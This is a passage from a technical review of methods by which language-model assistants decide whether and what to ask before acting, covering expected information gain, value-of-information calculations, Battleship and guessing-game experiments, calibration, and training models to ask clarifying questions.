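The simplest way to update is to leave the earlier questions and answers in the prompt and ask the model for new hypotheses. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o regularly proposed hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers, and that this got worse as the conversation grew. BED-LLM checks each hypothesis against every earlier answer and rejects it if the model gives the observed answer too low a probability. Without this filter, GPT-4o guessed only 25% of the animals, compared with 45% under plain prompting.

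If a real user answers a question wrongly, the filter may reject the right hypothesis, and it will reject it again each time the model proposes it. With the update that Grand and colleagues use, a hypothesis that conflicts with one answer keeps some probability and can recover, but the update requires an estimate of how often answers are wrong.

### Noisy answers that look informative

Many systems, including those of Hu and colleagues and of Kobalczyk and colleagues, assume that each hypothesis fixes the answer. The second term of the formula is then zero, so the score is just the entropy of the answer. In the table above, the question about thrash metal would score 0.89, almost as much as the one about Europe at 0.97, although its answer would reveal next to nothing about who the person is. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking about someone's favourite ice cream to learn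 their taste in films, where the answer is unpredictable but doesn't help.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues identify a similar mistake in a method for detecting ambiguous requests. The method measured the total uncertainty about the response across the user's possible intentions, instead of how much of that uncertainty a clarification would remove.

BED-LLM keeps the second term. This requires no extra model calls because the system already has the probabilities. The table shows how often GPT-4o identified the target within 20 questions, with 100 targets in each category. GPT-4o also answered the questions.

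| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Reasoning before each question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Model picks from the proposed questions by its own judgement | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| EIG, without filtering hypotheses | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Entropy of the answer only | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| EIG, with filtering (BED-LLM) | 93% | 86% | 64% |

The standard errors are 3 to 5 points, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance for animals but not for celebrities. Across all their tests, Choudhury and colleagues found that BED-LLM beat plain prompting by an average of 37.4 percentage points. The gain persisted when a different model answered the questions, which matters because a real user won't answer exactly as the questioning model predicts.

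Twenty Questions is a favourable case because most questions about an animal have a definite answer. Choudhury and colleagues also tested film recommendations, which were based on five multiple-choice questions about a simulated user's taste. Each simulated user was a language model playing a person with a written profile. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from plain prompting, but plain prompting came closer to BED-LLM than it did in Twenty Questions.

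In programming, the system can run code instead of relying on the model to predict answers. Kobalczyk and colleagues had models write several candidate programs for a loosely described task. Each question asked the user either to confirm or reject a test case or to give the right output for an input. Running each candidate shows exactly which answer it implies. The models wrote correct programs more often after four questions chosen by EIG than after four they chose unaided. Asking for the right output helped more than asking for a yes or no, though it would take a human user more effort. The advantage of EIG was smaller for the more capable models, both here and in the animal game.

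### People and models at Battleship

Grand and colleagues compared models with people in a version of Battleship. One player, the Captain, faces an 8×8 grid that hides four ships. On each turn, the Captain either shoots at a square or asks a yes-or-no question, which a partner who can see the ships answers. The Captain gets at most 40 shots and 15 questions. Forty-two people played 126 games, and models then played as Captain on the same 18 boards, with GPT-5 answering.

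Each question can be turned into a short program and run on thousands of possible boards to see how often the answer is yes. The researchers did this with a weighted sample of boards to calculate the EIG of every question, whoever asked it. They assumed that 10% of answers were wrong, so no question could gain more than 0.53 bits. The targeting score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found.

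| Captain | EIG per question (bits) | Questions that gain nothing | Questions per game | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.351 | 2.8% | 8.2 | 0.615 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 8.0 | 0.716 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 14.6% | 14.1 | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o, questions chosen by EIG | 0.476 | 1.2% | 14.3 | 0.471 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.242 | 18.5% | 14.9 | 0.367 |
| Llama 4 Scout, questions chosen by EIG | 0.469 | 0.2% | 14.8 | 0.393 |

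GPT-5 asked more informative questions than people did, while the two weaker models asked less informative ones and often asked questions that the game had already answered. Generating up to ten questions and choosing the one with the highest expected information gain made both weaker models' questions as informative as GPT-5's, but the models hardly played any better.

Llama and GPT-4o were failing to turn the answers to their questions into good shots. When they still asked their own questions but a program shot at the square most likely to contain a ship, Llama's score rose from 0.367 to 0.685 and GPT-4o's from 0.450 to 0.727. Choosing the questions by expected information gain as well raised the scores to 0.741 and 0.753. A program that asked no questions and always shot at the most likely square scored 0.614, about the same as people who asked eight questions a game. Most of the improvement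 in these weaker models therefore came from calculating the consequences of what they knew, and a smaller part came from asking better questions.

GPT-5 barely improved with the same help, from 0.716 to 0.722. Grand and colleagues suggest that the model may already do something equivalent in its reasoning. A model that strong may have less need for an explicit EIG calculation, at least in a game with simple rules.

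Missing hypotheses are also not a problem in Battleship, because a program can generate any legal board, but nobody has a program that generates everything a user might mean by "the old backup". Grand and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that a system could learn such a generator.

### Choosing experiments, and why calibration matters

The same calculation can pick a scientific experiment, with the experiment's result in place of the user's answer. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built from published biological data. Each case has a hypothesis and 16 related experiments with hidden results. The hypothesis might be that a certain drug makes a gene less active in a line of cancer cells. A system reveals one result at a time and tries to determine whether the hypothesis is true.

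Igoe and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3 to estimate the probability that a hypothesis is true and another to simulate the results of experiments. To score an experiment, the belief model first estimates the chance of a supportive result. The simulator then writes one supportive and one unsupportive result, and the belief model revises its probability separately for each. The expected information gain is the entropy of the current belief minus the average entropy of the two revised beliefs, with each weighted by the chance of its result.

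The first experiment the trained system chose this way gained 0.155 bits on average, about 2.5 times the 0.062 bits gained by the best model prompted to choose. The prompted models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A random choice gained 0.023 bits. The trained system clearly led on two of the three kinds of data and tied on the third, which concerned the effects of drugs on genes.

That ratio probably overstates the method's advantage. Igoe and colleagues measured every policy's gain with one of their own trained belief models, and that model changes its beliefs about 2.4 times as much as the evidence justifies. An experiment that changes the model's beliefs a lot counts as informative even if it makes them less accurate, and the EIG policy chose its experiments with a belief model from the same family. The probability assigned to the true conclusion is a better measure. By that measure,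 the system needed 30% to 40% fewer experiments than random choice, but did only slightly better than prompted Opus 5.

EIG depends on calibrated beliefs because it averages over the beliefs the model would hold after each possible result. Suppose the current belief is 0.5, and an experiment should move it to 0.6 or 0.4 with equal probability. The experiment would reduce entropy from 1 bit to 0.97 bits, so its EIG is 0.03 bits. Before training, Qwen3's updates were about eight times too large, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a belief p). A model with that error would predict a belief of 0.96 or 0.04 after the same experiment, and would calculate its EIG as 0.77 bits.

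A model that exaggerated the effect of every experiment equally would still tend to rank the best experiment first. Uneven errors lead to bad choices, as they do when a system ranks answers by confidence. Igoe and colleagues found such errors. All the models gave too little weight to results from drugs that work in the same way as the drug in question, and Opus 5 gave too much weight to broad summaries compared with specific measurements.

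However, a trained belief model that had to name the best experiment directly did no better than the other prompted models. Its better-calibrated probabilities helped only when a program used them to calculate the EIG. The study doesn't fully separate the effect of better beliefs from that of the selection method, because its main comparison changes both.

Systems for Twenty Questions can partly avoid the need for calibrated beliefs by listing many candidates and treating them as equally likely, though they still need good predictions of the answers. This doesn't work when the task is to judge a single hypothesis, or when the evidence favours one alternative over the other.

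Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Uncertainty in LLMs*, use calibration error to choose clarifying questions. Their method selects the questions that should do most to bring the model's probabilities into line with human judgements. They prove that without interaction this error can't fall below a certain level, and they report that interaction reduces it in practice. This fits the argument of Kirchhof and colleagues that training can't remove uncertainty about what a particular user wants.

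### Looking one question ahead

Most of these systems choose each question without considering later ones. For Battleship, Grand and colleagues also use a one-step lookahead to decide whether to ask. The system finds the question with the highest EIG, works out the best shot after each possible answer, and averages those shots' chances of hitting. It asks if 0.95 times this average is higher than the chance of a hit now, and otherwise it shoots. The factor of 0.95 slightly favours acting sooner.

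Suppose a ship occupies one of eight squares and the answers are always right. A shot now hits with probability 1/8. A question that splits the squares evenly would raise this to 1/4, and 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.24 is more than 0.125, so the system asks. After two more questions it knows the square and shoots, because another question couldn't raise the chance of a hit. On average, a question doesn't change the chance that a shot at any one square hits. Asking helps only because the system can choose a different square depending on the answer.

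With this rule, the weaker models spread their questions over the game instead of asking them all at the start. Llama's targeting score rose from 0.741 to 0.764, and Llama beat GPT-5 in 67% of simulated matches at about 1% of GPT-5's cost.

Looking one step ahead fails when questions are useful only in combination. Suppose an assistant needs to know whether Ann and Ben are free on the same day, and each is equally likely to be free on Monday or Tuesday. Ann's answer alone leaves the chance of a match at 0.5, so asking her has an EIG of zero. The same is true of asking Ben, so a system that looks only one question ahead would ask neither, even though the two answers together provide one bit. Redefining the unknown as the pair of days would solve this case, but EIG would then also count information that doesn't affect whether the days match.

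The computation needed grows quickly as a model looks further ahead. With five candidate questions and two possible answers to each, there are 10 outcomes to consider one step ahead and 1,000 three steps ahead. Grand and colleagues note that the general planning problem is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient solution is known.

Hu and colleagues simulated up to three steps, stopping there because of the computation required. The first step gave most of the benefit, and success rose gradually with the second and third. A pruned version that used about half as many tokens identified 62.2% of common objects, compared with 71.2% for the full version. Their method values a future turn by averaging over the questions the model might ask then, although a perfect planner would assume it asks the best one. When they tried that assumption, success fell to 63.7%, possibly because the highest of several rough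 estimates is usually too high.

### No rule for stopping

EIG ranks questions, but it doesn't determine when to stop asking. It is never negative, because on average an answer can't make a belief more spread out. A system that asked whenever the EIG was above zero would continue until it was certain or the user stopped answering. This problem doesn't show up in the guessing games because they limit the number of questions, and Igoe and colleagues assume every experiment costs the same.

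Kobalczyk and colleagues explicitly leave the decision of when to stop asking to future research. Their formula subtracts a penalty from the EIG, but their experiments give every question the same penalty, so it doesn't affect the choice of question. Using the penalty to decide when to stop would require specifying how many bits of information justify a given amount of the user's time.

No single conversion rate from bits to utility would work for every request, because entropy doesn't measure the stakes. If the assistant is 99% sure that the user means the January backup, asking gains 0.08 bits whether a mistake would delete the only copy of a thesis or an empty folder. To weigh a question's benefit against its drawbacks, the assistant needs to estimate the question's expected effect on utility.

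## Weighing a question's value against its cost

To decide whether a question is worth asking, an assistant has to measure its benefit on the same scale as its cost. The value of information (VoI) does this. It is the expected utility of the best decision after the answer, minus the expected utility of the best decision now. For a question q,

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(belief after y) − V(belief now).

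The sum runs over the possible answers y, p(y) is the probability of each answer, and V is the expected utility of the best act under a given belief. The assistant should ask the question if its value of information (VoI) is greater than its cost.

### Act, abstain or ask

When the assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to January being the right backup to delete, its best act is to do nothing, so V is 0. A clear answer would let it delete the right backup and earn 1, so the VoI is 1, or 0.9 after subtracting the 0.1 cost of asking. If the file log raises January's probability to 0.875, deleting January has an expected value of 0.375 and the VoI falls to 0.625, still well above the cost of asking.

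If the assistant's confidence p in January is above 0.8, deletion is worth p − 4(1 − p). Subtracting this from 1 gives a VoI of 5(1 − p), which stays above 0.1 until p reaches 0.98. With a penalty λ for errors and a question cost c of less than 1, the assistant should ask whenever

p < 1 − c/(1 + λ).

An assistant that can't ask abstains when its confidence is below 0.8 and deletes when it is above. One that can ask a fully informative question asks whenever its confidence is below 0.98 and never abstains. Abstaining becomes the best option again when the question is unlikely to help. If there is only a 5% chance that the user remembers which backup they meant, the VoI at 0.7 confidence is 0.05, which is less than the cost of asking.

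*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program that made this three-way choice. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something, then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against that probability, and the thresholds are the points where a different line becomes the highest.

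For example, take the backup payoffs, but suppose there is only one backup and the assistant is unsure whether the user wants to delete it. If p is now the probability that they do, deleting is worth 5p − 4 and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking is worth p − 0.1, because if the user says no, the assistant keeps the backup but earns nothing. The assistant should do nothing when p is below 0.1, ask when p is between 0.1 and 0.975, and delete when p is above 0.975.

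People may make a similar calculation. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask clarifying questions when their best available act has a large expected loss compared with what they could achieve with full information. This expected loss is the VoI of a perfectly informative question, and the 0.625 above is one example.

### Why free information can't hurt an ideal agent

Asking a question that has no cost can't make an ideal agent's decision worse on average. Suppose *a* is the agent's best act before asking. The agent can still choose *a* after any answer, so its best act then is at least as good as *a* under the new belief. The new beliefs average out to the old one, so the expected utility of *a*, averaged over the answers, is the same as before. The best acts after the answers are therefore worth at least as much on average as *a* is worth now.

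Checking the file log works the same way. The assistant has a 48% chance of finding that the user opened the January folder this morning, which would raise January's probability to 0.875 and make deleting it worth 0.375. Otherwise January's probability falls to 0.54, and deleting it is worth −1.31. Deleting January in both cases averages −0.5, the same as without the log. Deleting it only if the user opened it this morning averages 0.48 × 0.375 = 0.18. That is the log's VoI, and all of it comes from being able to act differently depending on what the log shows.

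If the assistant can also ask the user after checking the log, the log has no value. The assistant would ask at both 0.875 and 0.54, so checking the log wouldn't change what it does.

I. J. Good published a proof of this result in 1967. Ramsey had already proved it in a note he left unpublished, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper. The proof assumes that the agent has exact probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule, and that asking doesn't itself affect the outcome. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as one that puts the probability of January between 0.6 and 0.8.

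Language models can easily violate the assumption about updating. Suppose an assistant assigns January a probability of 0.7 and considers asking what colour the laptop was. It predicts that it would raise the probability to 0.9 whatever the user said. Deleting at 0.9 is worth 0.5, so it would calculate a VoI of 0.5 for an uninformative question. An ideal agent can't make this mistake, because the probability it expects to hold after hearing the answer to any question equals its current probability.

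### When information gain picks the wrong question

Expected information gain (EIG) counts every distinction between hypotheses, including those that don't affect the decision. Suppose the user might have any of four equally likely reasons for calling a backup old. If it is reason 1, 2 or 3, they mean the January backup, and if it is reason 4, they mean the March one. January has a probability of 0.75, so the assistant's best act for now is to do nothing.

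| Question | EIG | VoI |
|---|---|---|
| Is it reason 1 or 2? | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Is it reason 4? | 0.81 bits | 1 |
| Is it reason 1? | 0.81 bits | 0.25 |

The question with the highest EIG splits the reasons evenly. Half the time, the answer leaves only reasons that point to January, so the assistant earns 1. Otherwise, the answer leaves one reason for each backup, so the assistant still does nothing. Asking about reason 4 yields less information but always settles which backup to delete. Asking about reason 1 yields as much information as asking about reason 4 but is worth a quarter as much.

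If a wrong deletion had a utility of 0 instead of −4, each question's EIG would stay the same, but the assistant would delete January straight away, for an expected utility of 0.75. The even split would then have no value, because deleting January would be at least as good as any other action after either answer.

The two measures agree when the only task is to have an accurate belief. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that VoI becomes EIG if the reward is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives to the truth. Guessing games are close to this case because each object on the list requires a different guess.

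### Calculating the value with a language model

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns the formula into a procedure for language models that requires no training. The model gives every hypothesis a probability and considers only questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no. As in the EIG systems, it predicts how the user would answer each question under each hypothesis. It then adds each imagined answer to the conversation, re-estimates the probabilities and finds the best action. For each question, the system averages the values of these actions, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of asking. If any question has a positive result, the system asks the one with the highest result and repeats the process. Otherwise it acts.

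They tested this on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- guessing one of 100 animals, where a right guess earned 1
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, where a right diagnosis earned 10
- predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, given five earlier choices
- buying a product online from a request with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt"

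The alternatives were to ask nothing, to ask a fixed number of questions, to let the model decide when to stop, and to ask until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. Dong and colleagues tried several values for the fixed number and the threshold, and compared their method with the best-performing ones. The table shows selected average scores after subtracting the cost of questions. The published figures imply that the guessing score is the sum of the scores from ten animal games and one diagnosis, with a maximum of 20.

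| Model and task | Cost per question | VoI method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, animals and diseases | 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.40 (fixed number) |
| GPT-4.1, animals and diseases | 0.05 | 9.07 | 8.30 (fixed number) |
| GPT-4.1, flights | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.32 (fixed number) |
| GPT-4.1, shopping | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.54 (no questions) |
| Gemini, animals and diseases | 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (fixed number) |
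| Gemini, animals and diseases | 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (threshold) |
| Gemini, animals and diseases | 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

Dong and colleagues report that VoI matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In the table, it scored lower in four, so they presumably counted the two narrow losses as matches.

The largest reported gain is 1.36, the difference between 5.01 and 3.65. The paper also compares 14.14 with 11.49, a difference of 2.65, but that comparison is only with confidence thresholds, and asking a fixed number of questions did better than both. The 1.36 gain is also somewhat uncertain, because a separate set of results for the same model, task and cost has VoI at 4.05 and the best alternative at 3.79, a gain of only 0.26.

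An ideal agent never does worse on average than it would by asking nothing. Since Gemini did worse at a cost of 0.20, it must have overestimated the value of its questions.

A main attraction of VoI is that it should lead a model to ask more when the stakes are high. In diagnosis, GPT-4.1 asked about 8 questions with VoI and was right 78% of the time, compared with 6.5 questions and 65% with a confidence threshold of 0.9. Dong and colleagues also describe an animal game in which VoI stopped earlier than the threshold because little was at stake. But on average, at a cost of 0.05, GPT-4.1 asked more questions per animal with VoI (11.5) than with the threshold (8.5). Raising the cost from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced its VoI average only from 11.8 to 11.5, while Gemini's fell from 8.5 to 4.2.

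The method that Dong and colleagues call "parameter-free" removes only the need to choose a confidence threshold. A developer still has to supply the reward for a right answer, the cost of a question and the list of possible answers. Choosing these is better than choosing a threshold, because they have a meaning outside the method and the developer can reuse them when the model changes. In the experiments, though, the choice was easy, because the method used the same rewards and costs that determined its score.

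In part of the published data, using the wrong cost lowered scores. When the true cost was 0.01, Gemini scored 7.38 on animals and diseases if the method used that figure, but 6.01 if it used 0.05. GPT-4.1 lost only 0.17 from the same mistake.

### Corrections as a source of information

An assistant can also learn what the user wants by acting and waiting for a complaint. Suppose deleted backups go to a recycle bin, the user always notices a wrong deletion, and correcting it lowers utility by 0.2. Deleting January at 0.7 confidence then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, slightly more than the 0.9 for asking. But this depends heavily on the user noticing. If they overlook half of the wrong deletions, and each of those still has a utility of −4, the expected utility of deleting falls to 0.22. Deleting is better than asking only if the user catches more than 97% of the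 mistakes.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose REVOIR, a method that includes the user's possible corrections in the calculation. A language model writes several hypotheses about what the user intends and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores become weights that add up to 1. The model then proposes questions, simulates the user's answer under each hypothesis, updates the weights and drafts a response. Another prompt has a model rate how well that response would serve the user under each hypothesis. The system subtracts the cost of the exchange from the resulting value and compares the difference with the value of responding now. If the user can correct the response, the value of responding now includes the expected benefit of a second attempt.

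The REVOIR paper uses "VoI" for the expected value after the answer, without subtracting the value of acting now. For the backups at 0.875, its figure would be 1, while the usual definition gives 0.625. The decision is the same because REVOIR compares its figure with the value of acting now in a later step.

The first test used ambiguous questions from the CondAmbigQA dataset, with a language model playing the user. REVOIR applied a penalty based on how many words the user would have to read and write. The penalty was zero up to an allowance and grew beyond it. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with a short and a long allowance. A language model scored correctness from 0 to 1. The EIG version is REVOIR with information gain in place of task reward, and ReAct is a common prompting method in which the model reasons and decides for itself whether to ask.

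| Method | Questions, no corrections | Correctness | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.568 |
| EIG version, short | 2.0 | 0.526 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.560 |
| EIG version, long | 9.1 | 0.536 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR, short | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, long | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.562 |

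REVOIR asked about half as many questions when the user could correct the answer, while the number hardly changed for the EIG version with a long allowance. REVOIR's answers were not clearly better than ReAct's, but it needed fewer exchanges. With corrections allowed, the short version used about 2.2 questions and corrections in total, compared with 5.1 for ReAct.

More reasoning didn't make models ask more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, the model asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. They saw similar trends in other reasoning models and suggest that the extra reasoning goes into improving the answer rather than considering whether to ask. Similarly, Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training reduces abstention.

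With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher when it answered ambiguous questions directly than with any of the methods that asked clarifying questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions. The scoring didn't penalize length, so covering every reading was a good strategy. A user may also prefer a short list to a question, but covering every reading doesn't work for actions such as deleting a backup, since the assistant can't delete every backup the user might have meant.

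### Learning a user's household preferences

The second test, ADAPT, involves preparing breakfast in a simulated household. The user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, and the score is the share of these preferences that the result satisfies. REVOIR used Llama-3.1-70B and asked all its questions before starting. The table shows results for users who did not appear in the training data or in the examples given to the model.

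| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the fine-tuned model, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. The 59% comes from users whose full preferences were among the examples in the prompt, so the 56% is the better guide to how REVOIR would do with new users.

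Much of the improvement came from how REVOIR represented its belief. The version in the table keeps a separate probability for each preference. Another version uses the same rule for deciding whether to ask, but gives weights to a few complete lists of preferences. Without examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of new users' preferences, about the same as ReAct. ADAPT is a weak test of how REVOIR weighs value against cost, because each question cost only 0.0005.

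### Lookahead, computation and simulated users

Both methods look only one question ahead, so they share the weakness of one-step EIG. With VoI, even a question that gains a full bit can have a value of 0. In the guessing game with eight equally likely objects and the backup payoffs, a guess is worthwhile only if its probability of being right is above 0.8. An even split raises that probability from 1/8 to 1/4 for the best guess, so the agent still wouldn't guess and the question's VoI is 0. The second question's VoI is also 0. The third identifies the object and has a VoI of 1. At 0.1 per question, asking all three would earn 0.7 overall, but an agent that looks only one question ahead never asks the first.

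The animal game has a similar problem. With 100 equally likely animals and no penalty for a wrong guess, any informative yes-or-no question doubles the chance of a right guess from 1% to 2%, so its VoI is 0.01. If each question cost 0.05, a model that calculated VoI exactly would guess immediately. In the game that Dong and colleagues describe, however, the model calculated a VoI of 0.26 for the first question. It must have concentrated its belief on a few animals or overestimated how informative the answers would be. This error helped because it kept the model asking long enough to find the animal. Better calibration alone could therefore make a one-step method ask too few questions.

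Overconfidence, by contrast, can prevent a useful question. An assistant that assigns January a probability of 0.99 when it should assign 0.7 calculates a VoI of only 0.05, which is too low to justify asking.

The simulations also require a lot of computing. With five hypotheses and five questions, REVOIR works through 25 simulated answers before each decision. On CondAmbigQA it used between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens per conversation, four to eight times as many as ReAct. A version of ReAct that samples 20 responses and picks the best used even more, at 73,900 tokens, and reached a correctness of 0.564 when answers were final, compared with 0.553 for REVOIR with the long allowance.

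The tests used a simulated user, so they are weaker evidence about real users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people read conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. People agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but in only 8 of the 18 where it rejected the answer. Real users might therefore correct an assistant less often than the simulation suggests, which matters for a method that relies on corrections. When people preferred one of two answers, the automatic score favoured the same one in 41 of 57 cases. REVOIR performed well when the simulated user gave dismissive replies such as "Just go with your best guess", but people can be unhelpful in other ways too.

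### Who sets the utilities, and what an interruption costs

Neither method can work out how much a lost backup matters to its owner. Horvitz let LookOut's users enter the utilities themselves or set the two probability thresholds directly. Most people would probably find the thresholds easier. But in the backup example, raising the penalty for a wrong deletion from 4 to 99 moves the threshold at which the assistant stops asking from 0.98 to 0.999, and few users could judge that difference by feel. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents Ask2Decide, a benchmark in which a solver calculates the value of each missing fact. This is possible when the decision is a well-defined optimization problem.

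A fixed cost per question is also too simple, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. The tenth question is probably more annoying than the first, and a question is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else. Horvitz found that people took longer to be ready for help after opening a long email than a short one, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with long emails. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which examines long tasks, cites earlier studies of how long people take to recover from a badly timed interruption.

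In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) divide the cost of asking into notifying a person, the time they take to answer, and the value the task loses while it waits. In their model, several agents share one person who is available only some of the time. An agent can search its records for the missing information, work on other parts of its task, or ask. It can also keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

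Under these conditions, asking less often isn't always better. An agent with other work to do can ask early and continue while it waits, but one with nothing else to do may be better off searching first. In one example, under the best policy, adding one unit of other work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw questions can also increase the number that people answer while lowering the total burden, because agents can then keep searching after they ask.

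No score calculated from each task alone can always put several waiting questions in the best order. Wang and colleagues give an example with an urgent task A, whose answer is probably in the records, and a less urgent task B, whose answer probably isn't. If these are the only two, the person should answer A first. Adding a task C that only the person can resolve reverses the order. The person should now answer B while the agent working on A searches the records, because that agent will probably find the answer and leave the person free for C. An assistant that calculates the VoI of its own question can't account for this unless it has information about what the other agents need.

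One proposed policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% lower than the cost of always asking about the most urgent task. A second test used agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol to choose suppliers, with a program in place of the person. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the policy cost an average of 11.2% less than one that ignored the delays between tasks, but this average covers only ten sets of tasks, and the results varied widely. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the two policies cost the same.

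Agents in this model never act on a guess, and every answer they get is correct. The model can help decide when to interrupt someone about the backups, but it can't be used to weigh the interruption against the risk of deleting the wrong backup.

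## Training a model to ask

Calculating the value of every possible question during a conversation takes thousands of extra tokens. A developer can instead train the model to ask useful questions without that calculation, but the usual way of training assistants seems to make them less likely to ask.

### Why preference training favours answers

To train an assistant on human preferences, developers have people rank several possible next replies in a conversation. Training then makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. Because the raters see only one turn, they compare a complete answer with a clarifying question that hasn't yet led to one. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models rarely ask.

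Suppose ten raters compare two replies to the request to delete "the old backup". One reply reports that the January backup is gone, and the other asks which backup the user means. Seven raters have January in mind, so they prefer the first reply because it completes the task. Even if the other three prefer the question, a majority vote trains the model to delete the January backup, although deleting it has an expected utility of −0.5 and asking has 0.9.

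### Judging the outcome of the conversation

Zhang and colleagues propose that raters answer the model's clarifying question, see how it responds, and only then state a preference. In their experiments, language models acted as the raters. The data were Google searches for which annotators had listed several right answers, and each listed answer represented one simulated user who wanted that answer. A reply's score was the share of these users who got the answer they wanted. If a question and a direct answer tied, the direct answer won.

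In the backups example, there would be two simulated users. Deleting the January backups satisfies one of them, while asking can satisfy both, so asking is preferred. If a request has only one reading, asking and answering directly both satisfy every user, and the direct answer is preferred.

The method also checks whether the model can use the reply. Suppose a model names Merry Clayton as the singer on Gimme Shelter even after the user says they mean the tour. Asking then satisfies no more users than answering, so training favours the direct answer. Answering directly would be the right behaviour for a model like Qwen3-8B, which hardly benefited from clarification in the experiment by Baan and colleagues.

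Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 4% to 5% higher on F1 with this training than with single-turn preferences, and they decided whether to ask 3% more accurately. However, the method simulates one user for each listed answer, so it gives a rare reading the same weight as a common one. Even if 99 of 100 people mean the January backup, it simulates one user for each backup and rates asking above answering.

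*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to longer conversations. For each reply the model might give, a simulated user with a hidden goal continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average score of these continuations. The score is task success plus a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write. A question about an article's tone gets no immediate reward, but it is rewarded if the finished article is better.

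They trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the original model, with and without a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. The table shows results for the version trained with online preference learning. Document scores measure how much a document's wording overlaps with that of a target article.

| Measure | Original model | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document score | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
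| Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Right answers in mathematics | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Engagement when writing documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper reports an 18.5% relative improvement in task performance. The absolute gains over the prompted model were between 1.8 and 4 points. The large gain in engagement is less surprising because the training reward included a rating of engagement.

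In a study in which 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and time spent was 10.4% lower with CollabLLM. This is stronger evidence for the method than its results with simulated users, because the participants had their own intentions and could find questions annoying.

### Giving credit to the right question

*STaR-GATE* (2024), an early attempt to teach models to ask questions, trains a model on its own conversations, keeping those that led to good outcomes. It doesn't score the questions individually, so a question that revealed nothing can become a training example because a later question in the same conversation was useful.

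Information gain can provide a score for each question. In the backups example, training would go as follows:

1. The developer picks a hidden fact, such as that the user means March, and gives it to a simulated user but not to the model.
2. The model tries several questions, and the simulated user answers each one.
3. A scoring model estimates the probability of the hidden fact before and after each answer. The reward is the rise in its logarithm.
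4. Training makes questions with above-average rewards more likely, and the process repeats with other hidden facts.

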